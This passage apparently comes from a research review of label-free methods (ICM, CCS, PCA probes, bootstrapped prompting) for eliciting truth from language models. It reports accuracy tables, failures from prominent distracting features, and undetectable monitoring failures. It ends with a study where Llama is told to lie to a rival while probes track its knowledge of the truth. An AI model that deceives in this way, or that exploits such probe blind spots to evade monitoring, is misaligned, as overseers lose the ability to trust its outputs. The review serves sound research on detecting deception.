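They then trained Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels. The table compares these models with models trained on correct labels for the first two tasks and on labels from individual people for the third. The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two readings.

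| Task | Correct or human labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a solution to a school math problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is an answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Models are better than people at guessing the gender of a blog's author, and on this task ICM reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with rewards learned from ICM's labels. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

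They also designed a task that ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, exactly one mentioned the sun, and that one counted as better. The model was asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Preferring the poem that mentions the sun is a simple, consistent rule, but it isn't part of the model's idea of a good poem. ICM can find only concepts that the model already connects with the task's wording.

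### Why the first results looked so good

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of ICM matter. Depending on the task, examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labeled examples in its prompt. Much of the benefit of the correctly labeled examples therefore came just from making the task and its format clearer.

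A simple method closed 83–100% of the gap. In a process called bootstrapping, the model labels some examples without help, labels more with eight of those answers in its prompt, and repeats this with up to 128 answers. Between rounds, the method makes the labels consistent. In a math problem, for example, it marks the solution the model is most confident about as true and all solutions with a different answer as false. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that matching a few thousand correct labels on such tasks "is not a very high bar".

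They also found problems with the original comparison:

- On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule relied on the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and four of the wrong answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule made the model give all four the same label, so rejecting London, an obvious capital, also meant rejecting Saint Petersburg, a more tempting answer. This may have inflated ICM's accuracy.
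- With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels gained about 10 points. The simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size.
- They couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the official code. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then collapsed to about 46%.

### Tests with a stronger feature than truth

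All these tests had favorable conditions, in which no feature was more prominent than truth, about half the claims were true and every question had an answer. Canavan and colleagues built data sets that lack each of these conditions. They tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapped prompting and several newer methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They left out ICM because bootstrapping gives similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

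In the first test, the model was given two solutions to a school math problem, one right and one wrong, and had to identify the right one. The researchers picked one of the two at random and made it stand out in one of three ways. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that a professor had given the same answer, added extra exclamation points and question marks to the solution, or put it in the past or future tense. The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is the most prominent of the three features to the model.

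The second test used the LIAR collection of politicians' statements, in which political leaning and factual correctness are unrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness, as they should. When it was about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched leaning better. The three rules for spotting true statements failed in the same way earlier, but here the data were real and the prompt was about truth.

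Similarly, when the task was to identify sexually explicit comments on news sites, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

In a simple test, CCS and PCA probes did worse when trained only on correct math solutions. A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some harmless and others ending with the computer downloading and running malicious software. Canavan and colleagues trained each method on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were harmless, then measured how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a harmless one.

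When 99% or 100% of the training data were harmless, no method trained on them got more than 75% of such comparisons right. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, add that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because of distracting features such as length. They suggest using rough guesses to rebalance the training data, but if the guesses follow length instead of malice, the data would be balanced by length.

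The last test mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the math and uncertain about the opinions. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the math:

½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_M − μ_P)²]

M stands for the scores on math, P for the scores on political claims, and μ for their averages. When the averages are equal, the result is 90% if the political scores spread a third as widely as the math scores, and 50% if they spread equally widely. Every method without labels for this task scored below 60%, including some that ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time.

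Bootstrapped prompting failed by treating political claims like factual ones, and it marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS instead learned mainly to separate math from politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of math and political claims is artificial. This mixture probably made CCS's mistake more likely.

### Remedies

Cluster normalization normalizes each cluster of contrast pairs separately. It forms the clusters from the average activations of each pair's two halves. An activation that is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones averages 0 in every pair, so the clusters can't depend on it. "Banana" appears in both halves, so averaging doesn't remove it, and the pairs that contain it form their own cluster. The table shows accuracy on movie reviews with Mistral-7B.

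| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The gains with random words are large, but both methods still fall well short of a probe trained on labels. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization only on the math problems with a professor's opinion, where it brought no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA.

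They also added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in case the most prominent feature wasn't truth but one of the next few was. The probes were either random or the leading PCA directions, and they weighted them in one of two ways. The first uses no labels and reverses any probe that disagrees with those already added on more than half of the examples. The second gives more weight to probes that are better at judging which of two numbers is larger, an easy task with known answers. A probe that ranks 90% of these comparisons correctly gets about 55 times the weight of one that ranks 50% correctly.

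Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that tracked correctness more closely than political leaning on LIAR. They did not do so on the news comments, so they don't reliably avoid tracking a prominent feature instead of correctness.

Researchers can also train a probe directly on labels from an easy task. The hard examples aren't used in training, so their balance can't affect the probe. On the computer commands, this probe ranked 87% of pairs correctly with the larger Llama model, well above the other methods on unbalanced data. With the smaller model, it ranked only 67% correctly, while CCS reached 75% when its training data were balanced. Training on easy labels and the CCS loss together sometimes helped. No method did reliably well on all the tests.

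Some of these results are also better than a real user could expect, because Canavan and colleagues decided which end of the scale meant "true" for probes trained without labels by choosing the option that gave the higher score.

### Coherent with whose view?

Later work shows that ICM can find labels that fit many different viewpoints. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) told the model to answer as a member of a group, such as Democrats or people from Turkey, and used ICM to label survey questions. Given these labels as examples, the model correctly predicted the group's answers to other questions 71.7% of the time for countries and 81.9% for US political groups. With the groups' real answers as examples, its accuracy was 71.2% and 81.0%.

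The coherence of the labels mattered more than how many were correct. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did about eight points worse on both surveys. Compared with giving the model no examples, labels from ICM didn't help it predict the answers of Nigerians, Russians or US independents, and they made its predictions for Brazilians worse.

The same search, with the same score, finds Democrats' or Republicans' answers depending on the prompt. This is useful for representing different people's opinions, but it is a reason for caution when looking for truth. Even if the prompt doesn't name a group, the labels may reflect somebody's opinions, as Farquhar and colleagues predicted for methods of this kind.

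Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when coherence leads to correct answers. They consider a learner that has some labels and unlimited unlabeled questions, and that prefers sets of answers to which a pretrained model assigns high joint probability. They prove that the guaranteed accuracy is best when the model's probabilities match the process that generates the correct answers as closely as possible. For a learner with no labels, they offer only a conjecture. In both cases the information about correct answers comes from pretraining, so if the training text consistently repeats a mistake, the most coherent answer may be that mistake.

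### Failures that nobody sees

The researchers discovered these failures by comparing predictions with correct labels, which someone who needs a label-free method doesn't have. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A probe that found the wrong feature would still give confident answers, and the mistake could stay hidden until it caused serious harm.

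The quantities a user can observe without labels do little to show whether a method has found truth. A probe that separates "Banana" from "Shed" meets the consistency requirement about as well as one that finds sentiment. CCS and PCA can agree without having found truth, since both tend to find the most prominent feature. Shrivastava and colleagues saw ICM's accuracy rise and then collapse by comparing its labels with the correct ones, and a user without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop.

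The same problem affects the choice of prompt. With Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues improved accuracy by adding instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths. On a similar set of claims, the CCS probes for Mistral-7B were 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor. Cluster normalization didn't change this. Identifying the better prompt required correct labels.

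Users can test a method on questions with known answers, but a method that does well there may still fail on questions with unknown answers, which may contain distractions that the test questions lack. Users can also add a distraction themselves, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and see whether the method follows it. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it only covers distractions that somebody has thought of.

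Even with correct labels, a probe can look accurate without tracking truth if the labeled examples are too uniform. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B plays a game in which it should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained probes only on conversations with the ally, where the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. Two such probes, fitted to different wordings of the prompt, were both 100% accurate on new conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, one ranked true bits above false ones 98.6% of the time and the other only 8% of the time, so the second was mostly tracking the answer the game called for. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.
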